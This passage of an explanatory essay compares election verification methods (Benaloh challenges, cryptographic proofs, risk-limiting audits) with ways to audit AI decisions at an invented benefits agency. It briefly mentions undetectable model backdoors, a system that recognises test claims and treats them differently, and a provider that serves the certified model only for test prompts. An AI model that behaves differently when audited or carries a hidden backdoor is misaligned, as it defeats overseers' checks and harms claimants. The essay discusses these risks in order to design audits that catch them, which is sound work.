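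Reviewers who do read the file may still be swayed by the system's answer, an effect psychologists call automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

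Telling reviewers why the system gave its answer may not help. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases. On their own, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, which was not a significant improvement over seeing the predictions alone.

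Training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. Doctors who received correct advice from a language model scored about 85% on six cases, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%.

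Other experiments have found ways to improve review. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people followed wrong advice less often when the design made them think first, for example by having them decide before they saw the AI's answer. People liked these designs less. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) used mazes, where a highlighted path can be much easier to check than to find. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation made checking easy enough to be worth the effort.

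The agency could apply both ideas by having reviewers decide some claims before they see the system's answer, and by linking each reason for refusal to the page of the file that supports it. The links help only with errors that show up on the linked page. A reviewer who reads only that page won't find the old hospital record that the system overlooked.

In some ways a reviewer is in a worse position than a voter, because the voter already knows whom she chose and only has to compare that with the ballot, while the reviewer has to work out the right answer from the file. But the reviewer sees many cases, not just one ballot, so she may notice that the system keeps refusing people with the same disease.

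The agency can also measure how well its reviewers check. Jamroga and colleagues argue that voters' checks provide public evidence only if it is clear how many voters checked, how well they did it, and whether the errors they found would become known. Election officials can't test voters by printing false votes on real ballots, but the agency can safely test reviewers by adding old claims with known errors to their daily work. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage. If reviewers catch only 30 of 100 planted errors, their approval is weak evidence that a decision was right.

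## Cryptographic proof that the stated procedure was followed

Voters and reviewers who only skim a record may miss an error in it. End-to-end verifiable voting offers voters and outsiders a different, cryptographic check. The fourth premise of the case against internet voting is that this check still doesn't provide the evidence that paper would. The critics' argument is strong for the voter's phone but much weaker for the servers that collect and count the votes.

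*Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) describes how observers at a polling place can see that each eligible voter receives one ballot paper and puts one in the box. Nobody can watch an electronic ballot that way, so an end-to-end verifiable system has to publish evidence that people can check by calculation and that doesn't reveal anyone's vote.

### From the voter's choice to the published count

The election office starts with a public key and a private key. Anyone can encrypt a vote with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. Several trustees usually hold shares of the private key, so no single trustee can read a ballot.

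Many systems use ElGamal encryption, which works with remainders after division by a huge prime number. The private key is a secret number *x*, and the public key is *h* = *g*ˣ, where *g* is a fixed public number. To encrypt a vote *m*, the voter's device picks a random number *r* and computes the pair

(*g*ʳ, *m* · *h*ʳ)

Someone who knows *x* can raise *g*ʳ to the power *x*, which gives *h*ʳ, and divide by it to recover *m*. Without *x* or *r*, recovering *m* is practically impossible. If there were no random number, every vote for Alice would look the same when encrypted, and anyone could identify those votes by encrypting Alice's name.

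The system then puts the encrypted ballot on a public list, called a bulletin board. The voter gets a tracking code, which lets her confirm later that her encrypted ballot is on the list. Anyone can keep a copy of the list, so officials can't secretly change it.

One way to count the votes is to add them while they are still encrypted. If the device encodes a yes as *g*¹ and a no as *g*⁰, multiplying all the encrypted ballots gives an encryption of *g* raised to the number of yes votes. The trustees decrypt only this total. Each ballot needs a proof that it encrypts either *g*⁰ or *g*¹, because otherwise a voter could encrypt *g*¹⁰⁰⁰ and cast a thousand yes votes.

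The other way is to shuffle the ballots before decrypting them, as in sVote and VoteSecure. Each trustee in turn reorders the ballots and re-encrypts each one with new random numbers, so that it looks different but contains the same vote.

A dishonest trustee could replace some ballots while shuffling them. Each trustee therefore supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In a simple version, the trustee publishes the shuffled list and a spare, which is a different shuffle of the original list. Someone then flips a coin. If it lands heads, the trustee reveals how to turn the original list into the spare, and if it lands tails, how to turn the spare into the final list. Neither answer alone connects the original list with the final one. But if the trustee replaced a ballot, at least one of the two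 steps must be false, so the coin flip has at least an even chance of exposing the fraud. After 20 rounds, each with a new spare, a dishonest trustee has at most about one chance in a million of going undetected.

Real systems use faster proofs and calculate the challenge from the published lists instead of flipping coins. The trustee still has to commit to the lists before learning the challenge.

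In *An open engine for checking ballots*, Kiniry and Zimmerman divide the evidence into three checks: that each ballot was cast as intended, recorded as cast, and counted as recorded. Checking the count doesn't depend on ordinary voters, because any party or newspaper with a programmer can verify the published proofs. Checking the recording requires some voters to look up their tracking codes. Checking that a ballot was cast as intended is the hardest, because only the voter knows whom she meant to choose, and she can't do the encryption in her head.

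### The Benaloh challenge

The usual way to check that the device encrypted the right vote is the Benaloh challenge, which the cryptographer Josh Benaloh devised. It has four steps:

1. The voter chooses Alice, and the device encrypts a vote.
2. The device displays a short fingerprint of the encrypted ballot. This is a commitment, because the device can no longer change the ballot without changing the fingerprint.
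3. The voter decides whether to cast this ballot or challenge it.
4. If she challenges it, the device has to reveal the random number *r*. She uses a second device to encrypt a vote for Alice with the same *r* and compares the fingerprints. Then she throws this ballot away and starts again.

If malware encrypted a vote for Bob in the first step, a challenge will expose it, because no value of *r* will turn a vote for Alice into the same encrypted ballot. The vote is encrypted before the voter decides whether to test it, so the malware can't cheat only on untested ballots.

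If each ballot has a probability *c* of being challenged by the voter and malware alters *k* ballots, the chance that no altered ballot is challenged is (1 − *c*)ᵏ. If voters challenge only 1% of ballots and the malware alters 500, that chance is 0.7%. This calculation assumes that the malware can't predict who will challenge. If it can identify a voter who never does, it can alter her vote without risking a challenge.

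### What goes wrong on a phone

The voter needs a second device to run the checking app. If she runs it on the phone she votes with, malware can control both apps and make them agree. The second device also has to be free of that malware.

The voter also has to understand why she tests a ballot she will throw away and casts one she hasn't tested. The Princeton CITP statement calls this highly counterintuitive for most voters. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* similarly describes the systems that come closest to providing the right evidence as “not readily usable by a typical voter”.

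Letting her test the ballot she casts would be simpler, but it would turn *r* into a receipt. She could give *r* to a vote buyer, who would use it to encrypt a vote for Alice and check whether the result matched her entry on the public list. Online, a buyer could automate this for thousands of people.

Other designs run into the same conflict. The leader of a team building a voting protocol called DAVINCI wrote in a comment on the Princeton CITP statement that the protocol's servers re-encrypt each ballot, so voters can't prove how they voted. Voters then can't easily verify exactly what the system stored, which he called an “honest tradeoff.”

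Few voters are likely to check at all, and the arithmetic is the same as for ballot-marking devices. If 100,000 people vote online and one candidate leads by 2,000 votes, malware has to switch 1,000 votes to erase the lead. If 0.5% of voters check properly, about five of the 1,000 whose votes were switched will see that something is wrong, and none of them could prove it to officials.

### The dispute over VoteSecure

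The developers of VoteSecure know these problems well. Kiniry and Zimmerman both contributed to *The Future of Voting* (Dzieduszycka-Suinat, Murray and colleagues, 2015), a feasibility study of end-to-end verifiable internet voting. Free and Fair says it spent 16 months on VoteSecure with two partners that specialise in cryptographic voting.

Instead of the Benaloh challenge, VoteSecure has the voter enter a code into a second device, which shows the choices in the encrypted ballot she is about to cast. This is easier to understand, but it brings back the problem of receipts. In his December 2025 critique for Princeton CITP, Appel wrote that the published documents didn't explain how a voter could check her ballot without being able to prove how she voted.

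The January statement also describes an attack. The second device will often be a PC whose owner decides what software runs on it. That software could extract the ballot's random numbers, and the voter could sell them.

The flaw that Teague and Pereira found in January 2026 allows a clash attack, in which several voters get the same receipt, as in the Helios example. Kiniry and Zimmerman have since written that versions 1.1 and 1.1.1 correct three issues that independent researchers found in the first releases, but they don't name the issues.

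Malware on a voter's phone is harder to fix. Appel pointed out that VoteSecure's threat model, which lists the attacks its developers considered, marks a voter's compromised device as "Out of Scope". Tusk answered in a radio interview that malware is a risk whenever anyone goes online, and that polling places and mail-in ballots have their own mishaps. Appel replied that officials can usually measure and recover from the loss of a crate of ballots, whereas a remote attacker could alter online votes invisibly and on a huge scale.

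Kiniry and Zimmerman compare VoteSecure to the engine of a car. The vendor has to keep the checking app independent of the voting app and plan for infected devices. They say VoteSecure provides software independence if the vendor implements it correctly and voters and auditors do the necessary checks, but they acknowledge that the voters' checks are voluntary.

The two sides disagree less about the cryptography than about whether those conditions will hold. The experiments with printed ballots give good reason to doubt that they will, since most people didn't carefully read even a printed ballot they were holding. Kiniry and Zimmerman make a stronger point when they observe that existing methods don't necessarily let people verify all three steps either. A soldier who emails her ballot today can't verify any of them, so a system built on VoteSecure could be better for her than email and still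 be worse than paper. No public election has used VoteSecure, and its developers haven't yet measured how it performs with a realistic number of ballots.

### Accountable algorithms

Similar methods can help people check computer decisions outside elections. Edward Felten, Kroll's co-author, wrote in 2012 that electronic voting had first made him think about this problem. He called a public algorithm accountable if a sceptical member of the public can verify afterwards that it produced the correct output in a particular case. Accountability in this sense differs from transparency, which means that the public knows what the algorithm is.

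Felten's example was an airport that searches 5% of passengers at random. Each morning, the security agency picks a secret number *R* and publishes a commitment to it. Officials then roll dice in public to get a second number, *Q*. The day's key is *K* = *R* + *Q*, and a public formula combines *K* with a passenger's name to decide whether to search her.

Passengers can't predict the result because they don't know *R*. The agency can't single anyone out because it fixed *R* before the dice roll. In the evening it reveals *R*, so every passenger can repeat the calculation.

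Some inputs have to stay secret, such as a list of people the agency always searches. The agency can commit to the list with a hash tree. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. The agency hashes the names, hashes the results in pairs, keeps pairing and hashing until one string is left, and publishes that string. To prove later that someone was on a list of a million names, the agency need only show her about 20 strings, and she learns practically nothing about who else was on it.

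Felten argued that such a system works even if most people never check. The critics say the opposite about internet voting, but both can be right. A passenger who finds a mismatch can show everyone the calculation, so one careful passenger may be enough. But a voter who finds a mismatch cannot prove it, because nobody else knows whom she chose.

### Committing to the rule

Kroll and colleagues extended this idea to decisions such as tax audits and visas. They wanted people to be able to verify procedural regularity, meaning that an organisation consistently applied an announced set of rules. It should have fixed the rules before it knew whom they would affect, and someone should be able to reproduce each decision from the rules and the inputs.

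The simplest commitment is *c* = H(*m*, *r*), where H is a hash function, *m* is the file, and *r* is a random number that serves as the opening key. Publishing *c* fixes *m* without revealing it. Without *r*, anyone could hash the word “refused” and check whether the result matched the published commitment to a neighbor's decision.

An organisation could still commit to nonsense, or refuse to open the commitment later. Kroll and colleagues therefore add zero-knowledge proofs. The organisation commits to the decision rule, the inputs in a particular case, and the outcome. It then proves that applying the committed rule to the committed inputs gives the committed outcome. Anyone can verify this proof without seeing the rule, the inputs or the outcome, and a court can order the organisation to open the commitments if someone challenges the decision.

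Before the year begins, the invented benefits agency could publish commitment A to the model and the software around it. It would open A privately for the authority that certified the system, which would confirm that this is the version the laboratory tested. When a claim arrives, the agency would commit to the form and medical records, give the claimant the opening key for her own file, run the model, commit to the decision, and publish the proof.

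The claimant can compare the committed file with her own copies. If an old hospital record is missing, she will know the model never received it. Everyone else sees only meaningless strings and a proof, and learns nothing about her health. The agency can also prove more about a decision, for example that it would have been the same if the claimant's sex had been recorded differently.

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same file can produce different decisions. A dishonest official could run a borderline claim repeatedly until the model refused it, and each run would follow the rule. Kroll and colleagues describe this danger for lotteries, where a computer can try millions of draws in minutes. They propose calculating all the random choices from one recorded number, called a seed, that nobody involved can control. The agency could derive the seed for each claim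 from a number it committed to in advance, a public dice roll and the claim number. Each file would then have only one permissible answer.

### Proving which model ran

Certifying one version of a system doesn't ensure that anyone uses that version. Kroll and colleagues report that many American jurisdictions have run updated, uncertified voting software in place of the certified version to get bug fixes or new features. They wrote in a 2016 summary of their work that it is very hard to tell which software a computer is actually running. An AI vendor might also want to substitute a smaller model because it costs less to run.

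The strongest evidence is a zero-knowledge proof of inference, which shows that a committed model produced a particular output without revealing the model. Producing the proof takes a lot of computation, because the prover has to turn billions of multiplications into statements that a verifier can check. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) proved a run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a far smaller model. *zkPyTorch* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2025) took about 150 seconds per token (a word or part of a word) for a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

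If the agency needed 15 minutes of computing per claim, 100,000 claims a year would take 25,000 hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $50,000, or 50 cents a claim, which a benefits agency could easily afford. But this assumes a fairly small model that reads a short file and decides in a single step. At 150 seconds per token, generating the proof for a 500-token letter would take almost 21 hours. Newer methods are probably faster, but the leading models are also much larger than the ones assumed here.

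The proof software can have flaws, as sVote's did. Proofs about neural networks are no simpler than sVote's, and they usually require converting the model's arithmetic to whole numbers. The converted model's answers may differ slightly from the original's, so the certifier has to test the converted model.

Hardware attestation takes much less computation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in a chip, which measures the software it loads and signs the result. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the measurement with that of the certified version. The agency's evidence therefore depends on the manufacturer and on the secrecy of the key. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) extracted such keys from recent server hardware using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack required physical access to the machine, which a remote hacker would not have, but the vendor that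 might want to substitute a cheaper model often keeps the machine in its own building.

Outsiders without access to the hardware can look for statistical differences between a service's answers and those of the model it claims to run. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent the same prompts to commercial services and to reference copies of Meta's Llama models. For 11 of 31 services, the answers differed too much to have plausibly come from the same distribution. This doesn't prove dishonesty, since a service may have compressed the model to save memory or changed a setting. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that such tests are less reliable when the substitute is very similar to the stated model, or when the provider uses it for only some requests. A provider that recognises the test prompts could also use the stated model only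 for those.

The agency has a simpler option that an election office lacks. Its auditors are allowed to see the files, so they can open a random sample of commitments and rerun the committed model. If 1% of decisions differ from that model's output, 500 reruns have a 99.3% chance of finding at least one mismatch. The agency would need to specify exactly how the arithmetic is done, because the same model can give slightly different results on different chips. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when nobody outside the organisation may see the model or the files, or when the public doesn't trust the auditors.

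### A valid proof of a wrong decision

All these methods check whether the declared model processed the declared file. Kroll and colleagues state that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good policy. The table applies this distinction to five possible failures at the agency, assuming the agency publishes commitments and proofs for every claim.

| What goes wrong | Would the published evidence reveal it? |
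|---|---|
| The vendor substitutes a cheaper model | Yes |
| An official reruns a claim until the model refuses it | Yes, if a public rule fixes the seed |
| A clerk leaves a hospital record out of the file | Only if the claimant checks the committed file |
| The model ignores hospital records more than a year old | No |
| The vendor hid a backdoor in the model before certification | No |

If the model ignores old hospital records, it will wrongly refuse 5,000 people a year, and the agency can publish a valid proof for each of those refusals. The proofs might make matters worse if a tribunal mistook them for evidence that the decisions were right.

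Elections have less of this problem because the correct result is the sum of the votes. A proof that the count followed the rules, together with evidence that each encrypted ballot contains what the voter chose, therefore shows that the result is right.

### Deciding first, choosing the audit afterwards

The Benaloh challenge offers the agency a check that doesn't depend on proofs about neural networks. The voter tests a ballot she could have cast, and the device has to commit to it before she decides whether to cast or test it. In a laboratory test, by contrast, the system may recognise old claims and treat them differently. The idea transfers easily to auditing AI decisions, though none of the voting researchers discussed here propose using it that way.

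Each evening, the agency publishes commitments to the files and decisions for all 400 of that day's claims. Officials then roll dice in public to choose eight claims, and examiners decide those eight again from the original records without seeing the system's answers. Because nobody knows which claims the dice will pick when the system decides them, neither the system nor the staff can take special care over the audited ones.

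Suppose the system wrongly refuses 5% of claims in a way a careful examiner would notice. Eight audits have about a 34% chance of including at least one of these refusals. After ten working days and 80 audits, the chance is about 98%. The audits continue for as long as the system is in use, so a model that worked properly at first and changed its behavior later would still be audited.

A voter has to throw away the ballot she challenges, because testing it reveals how she voted. The agency doesn't have this problem, because an examiner is allowed to know what it decided. An audited decision can stand if it was right, and the agency can correct it if it was wrong.

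The list has to include every decision, or the agency could leave out those it doesn't want audited. Claimants can help prevent this by checking that their own decisions appear, as voters do with tracking codes. Each entry also needs to be tied to a unique claim number. Otherwise the agency could show the same entry to two people it had refused for the same reason, and one of the two decisions could never be audited.

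## Checking decisions after the fact

The nightly dice audit works because the benefits agency keeps every claimant's file, so an examiner can decide the claim again. An election office that accepts votes online has no comparable record. The fifth premise of the case against internet voting is that ballot secrecy prevents anyone from reconstructing the votes afterwards. AI decisions seldom have to stay secret from the organisation that makes them, but some are hard to check for other reasons.

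### Elections without paper

Suppose officials discover a month after an online election that malware on the vote-counting server may have falsified its records. If the votes had names attached, they could ask a sample of voters whether the records were right, but ballot secrecy rules this out.

If officials asked everyone to say again how they voted, they would in effect be holding a new election. By then people would know who had won. Some would have changed their minds or forgotten how they voted in the minor races, others would lie, and officials would have nothing to compare the answers with.

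Something similar happened in Sarasota County, Florida, in 2006. Benaloh, Jones and colleagues (2011) report in *SOBA* that the county's paperless machines recorded no vote for the US House of Representatives from about 15% of voters, far more than would have skipped the race on purpose. The missing votes probably decided the contest. Some researchers blamed a confusing screen layout and others blamed the machines. The machines had not kept enough evidence to settle the cause or show how those voters had meant to vote.

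In the same year, misconfigured scanners in Pottawattamie County, Iowa, miscounted absentee ballots in every contest and got two outcomes wrong. The county auditor ordered a hand recount, which corrected both. Iowa's equipment failed at least as badly as Florida's, but Iowa had paper ballots to recount. Louisiana is now the last state that uses paperless machines statewide on Election Day, according to *The real election tech vulnerabilities in 2026* (Gibson, 2026).

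### How a risk-limiting audit works

A full hand count would check the result of any election held on paper ballots, but it is slow and usually unnecessary. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine randomly drawn ballots until they have strong evidence that a full count would confirm the reported result. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result. Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full count when the reported outcome is wrong, whatever the cause of the error.

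A risk limit of 10% means that if the wrong candidate has been declared the winner, the audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting the result. It does not mean that one result in ten is wrong. The audit can't overturn a correct result, because it changes a result only after a full count.

Officials first need good evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. Without it, as Lindeman and Stark put it, the audit “might be mere theater”. They also need a manifest, a list of how many ballots are in each box, so they can number every ballot and draw numbers at random.

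In a comparison audit, the auditors read each ballot they draw and compare it with the machine's record of the same ballot. The number of ballots they need to draw depends on the diluted margin, *m*, which is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. Suppose voters cast 10,000 ballots and the machines report 4,000 votes for Alice and 3,500 for Bob. Alice's lead is 500 votes, so *m* is 5%.

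If Alice did not really win, the machines must have overstated her lead by at least 500 votes. One ballot can account for at most two of those, when the machine takes a vote from Bob and gives it to Alice. At least 250 of the 10,000 ballots must therefore be wrong, which is a proportion of *m*/2. The chance that *n* random draws all miss them is at most

(1 − *m*/2)ⁿ

This falls to 10% when *n* is about 4.6/*m*. Lindeman and Stark's rule is slightly stricter, letting auditors stop after 4.8/*m* ballots if they find no discrepancies. That is 48 ballots for a margin of 10%, 96 for Alice's 5% and 480 for 1%. Under the 4.6 rule, a single ballot switched from Bob to Alice would force a full hand count, while under the 4.8 rule it adds 7/*m* ballots to the sample. A smaller error in Alice's favor, such as a faint mark for Bob that the scanner missed, adds 1.4/*m*.

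The number of ballots auditors need to check hardly depends on how many were cast. Lindeman and Stark calculate that auditors could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California by checking roughly 97 of 13.7 million ballots. Their calculation assumes a simpler audit, which only counts the votes in a random sample and needs no machine record of individual ballots. The sample could be this small because Obama had a large lead. If the winner had received 52% of the vote, the expected sample would have been 3,860 ballots.

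Officials in Merced County, California, used a comparison audit in 2011 to check a mayoral race with a margin of 2.7%. Four people each supplied two digits of a starting number, which a public formula turned into a list of 198 ballots out of 7,120. Every ballot on the list matched its record, and the audit stopped.

Ballot secrecy complicates even auditing, because auditors need a record of each ballot, but publishing complete records would help vote buyers. Benaloh and colleagues cite a sample ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, with 18 contests and more than 589,000 ways to fill it in. A buyer could tell a voter to choose Alice for mayor and an unusual combination in the other races, then look for that combination in the published records. To prevent this, Benaloh and colleagues propose publishing each contest separately, with a cryptographic commitment to which votes came from the same ballot.

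### Sampling the agency's decisions

The benefits agency can give its auditors whole files, including names. If examiners re-decide a random sample of 299 of the year's 100,000 claims from the original records and find no errors, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the error rate on current claims is below 1%, by the 3/*n* rule for laboratory tests. To say with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need a sample of 2,995 claims with no errors.

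At eight claims a night, the dice audit would reach 299 claims in 38 working days and 2,995 in a year and a half. If the auditors can't find a file, they should count it as an error. Otherwise, someone could hide a bad decision by losing the paperwork. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), election auditors take the same precaution by interpreting a missing ballot in the way that is worst for the audit.

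A sample with no errors is much weaker evidence about small groups. If 2% of claimants have a particular disease, about six of the 299 claims will be theirs. Even if the system decided all six correctly, its error rate for that group could be as high as 39%. Suppose it wrongly refuses a quarter of these claimants, or 500 people a year. Those refusals make up 0.5% of all claims, and the audit has a 22% chance of finding none of them.

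The agency could solve this by drawing 299 claims from that group alone, but nobody there would have thought to sample claimants with old hospital records separately unless they already suspected a problem.

The main difference from an election is still that every claim has its own outcome. If Alice leads by 10%, the machines could have switched 4% of the ballots from Bob to her and she would still be the right winner. But after the agency's clean sample, there could be nearly 1,000 wrong decisions a year, and a claimant can't learn from the sample whether hers is one of them.

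The difference also affects what happens when an audit goes badly. In an election, a full hand count takes days or weeks and produces the right winner. The agency's equivalent is to decide all 100,000 claims again, which would take a year of work by all 50 examiners the system replaced. In practice the agency would try to find the fault and reopen only the claims that the fault could have affected.

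### When the right answer is available

All of this assumes that examiners can tell whether a decision was wrong. Election auditors can assume this almost by definition. *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended* (Rivest, 2018) treats the paper votes as the “ground truth”, the correct answer against which to check the machines, and treats a full manual count as correct even though people make counting mistakes. For AI decisions, the availability of ground truth varies a great deal.

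| Where the right answer is | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| In the file, or obtainable with a few inquiries | An accusation of benefit fraud | Decide a random sample again |
| In the future | A mammogram read as clear | Wait, then compare with later diagnoses |
| Nowhere, because the decision prevented it | Detention before trial | Look at similar people whom other judges released |
| In dispute | A borderline disability claim | Measure how often qualified people disagree |

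### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's fraud decisions were of the easiest kind to check, but the agency did not check them in time. In October 2013 it began using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system that could accuse people of fraud without human involvement. The system had flagged 53,633 cases by August 2015, when the agency stopped allowing this, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

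*Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he had misled it and owed $19,910. It took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015, after someone finally looked at the information he had sent, the agency declared its findings void and returned the money. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that other people lost their homes or went bankrupt.

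The state reviewed the findings only after the system had stopped making them. The first review covered 22,427 cases and found that 93% were wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017). A second review, with results in the State of Michigan's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), covered every case in which the person had not appealed.

| How the agency had made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
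|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended to cheat. The agency had still accused them of fraud, and its penalties could raise what they owed to several times the original sum.

A very small audit would have exposed the problem. With 85% of the automated findings wrong, an investigator who reviewed two at random would have had only a 2% chance of finding both correct. Detailed records also existed. When the state settled a lawsuit over MiDAS, a mediator used them to work out how many people the system had affected and how much money the agency had seized, according to the State of Michigan (2022).

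Election researchers distinguish between a system that people could audit and one that they do audit. Park and colleagues compare having an auditable system but not auditing it to collecting receipts and never checking them against the credit card bill. MiDAS shows that the distinction also matters outside elections.

Some signs of trouble were visible without an audit. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals passed 26,000 cases in April 2015 and that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that reached them. But people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so an official could still have believed that the other findings were sound. Checking that would have required a random sample of findings.

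The 44% figure shows that the investigators let many bad findings through. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't measure how much they helped, because the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes records that point to a fault in importing data, which meant that the system often accused people without having all the information it needed. An auditor who saw only the imported data could have repeated the mistake. When the agency returned fraud decisions to its staff, it had them contact the claimant or the employer if they needed more information.

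### Mammograms and the two-year wait

If a radiologist misses a cancer on a mammogram, the cancer may cause symptoms before the woman's next screening. Doctors call this an interval cancer, and the number of interval cancers is one of the best measures of how many cancers a screening programme misses.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that used this measure. The researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups and followed them for two years. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram, and marked suspicious areas for them. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

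| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of known cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Nobody could have calculated the sensitivity on the day of the screening, because it depends on the interval cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women compared only the cancers each method found at screening, 6.1 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The researchers did not yet know how many cancers each method had missed.

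The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, which ecancer presents as a reduction. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. The trial did show what it was designed to show, that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%. The higher sensitivity with AI was statistically significant, and 98.5% of women without cancer were correctly cleared in both groups.

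Even after two years, some cancers may remain undiscovered. Random assignment should have put roughly equal numbers of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors had found 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Part of the gap may be due to chance. The rest is probably due to cancers not yet found in the other group, including some that might never have made the women ill.

Waiting for confirmed diagnoses also makes an audit out of date. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the full results appeared in January 2026. A hospital may have replaced its AI system or its scanners by then. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. When the researchers then ran the system on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect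 anyone's care, the data had shifted enough that they needed to recalibrate its threshold. Hospitals can look for such shifts immediately, as an early warning while they wait for the diagnoses.

The Swedish trial would have been impossible under ballot secrecy. The researchers had to link each mammogram to the same woman's diagnosis up to two years later, and an election office must destroy the equivalent link between voter and ballot.

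### Defendants whom nobody released

A missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, but nobody learns how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, after a 2017 paper of that name by Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues.

Suppose a bail system scores 1,000 defendants and a judge follows its advice, releasing 700 and detaining 300. Police arrest 105 of the 700 again, or 15%, as the system predicted. It also predicted that 50% of the other 300 would be arrested again if released. If that was right, detaining them prevented 150 arrests. If the true figure was 20%, it prevented only 60, and the other 240 people were jailed even though they would not have been arrested again. The court's records can't show which figure is right, because the 300 were never released.

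A larger sample would not help, because every file on a detained defendant lacks the same fact. Retraining the system on the court's own records would not help either, since those records cover only people a judge released.

One solution is to release some high-scoring defendants at random. If the court released 30 of the 300, police would arrest about 15 of them if the system was right and about six if the true rate was 20%, a large enough difference to notice. But the court would be releasing people it believed to be dangerous in order to test that belief. A lender can run the same experiment more easily by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse, because it risks only its own money.

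A court can also learn from differences between judges. Suppose it assigns cases at random, and a more lenient judge gets another 1,000 defendants. She releases 900, and police rearrest 145 of them. That is 200 more releases and 40 more rearrests than under the stricter judge, which suggests a rearrest rate of 20% among the extra 200, not 50%. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used differences of this kind in New York City for *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018).

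The method assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone the strict one would, plus some others. It provides no evidence about the 100 defendants whom neither judge would release. It also works only while judges differ. If the court made every judge apply the same threshold to the same score, nobody would release the extra 200, and there would be no evidence that the score was too high.

For detained defendants, then, a court is in much the same position as officials after a paperless election, because it has no record it can use to check its decisions. The cause is different, since the court knows who the defendants are.

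### Claims on which examiners disagree

Even paper ballots can be ambiguous. Benaloh and colleagues note that Al Franken beat Norm Coleman in Minnesota's 2008 Senate race largely because people in the hand recount interpreted some ballots differently from the machines. The law specifies who interprets a doubtful mark, and Lindeman and Stark want officials to settle the rules of interpretation before an audit begins.

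The benefits agency could also name an authority, such as a panel of doctors, and treat its answer as correct. The audit could then go ahead, but the disagreement would remain, because another panel might decide differently.

A more informative audit would have two examiners decide each of the 299 claims independently. Suppose they disagree about 45 of them. The auditors can then fairly count the system's errors only on the other 254. If the system matches the examiners on all 254, its error rate on such claims is probably below 1.2%. The agency should report the 45 separately, because a high rate of disagreement limits how far anyone can check these decisions.

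The agency also needs to decide in advance what counts as an error. Otherwise, an official who disliked the result could reclassify the mistakes as reasonable differences of opinion.

### Auditing a system that keeps running

An election audit ends when officials confirm a winner, but the agency's system keeps making decisions. Its auditors will want to check the results as they come in, which can mislead them.

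Suppose they find one error in the first 299 claims. One error in 473 claims would also support an error rate below 1%, so they check another 174 and find no more errors. This gives the system a second chance to pass. A system that gets 1% of claims wrong has a 5% chance of passing at 299 claims and a total chance of about 7.6% of passing by 473, and each further round of checking raises that total.

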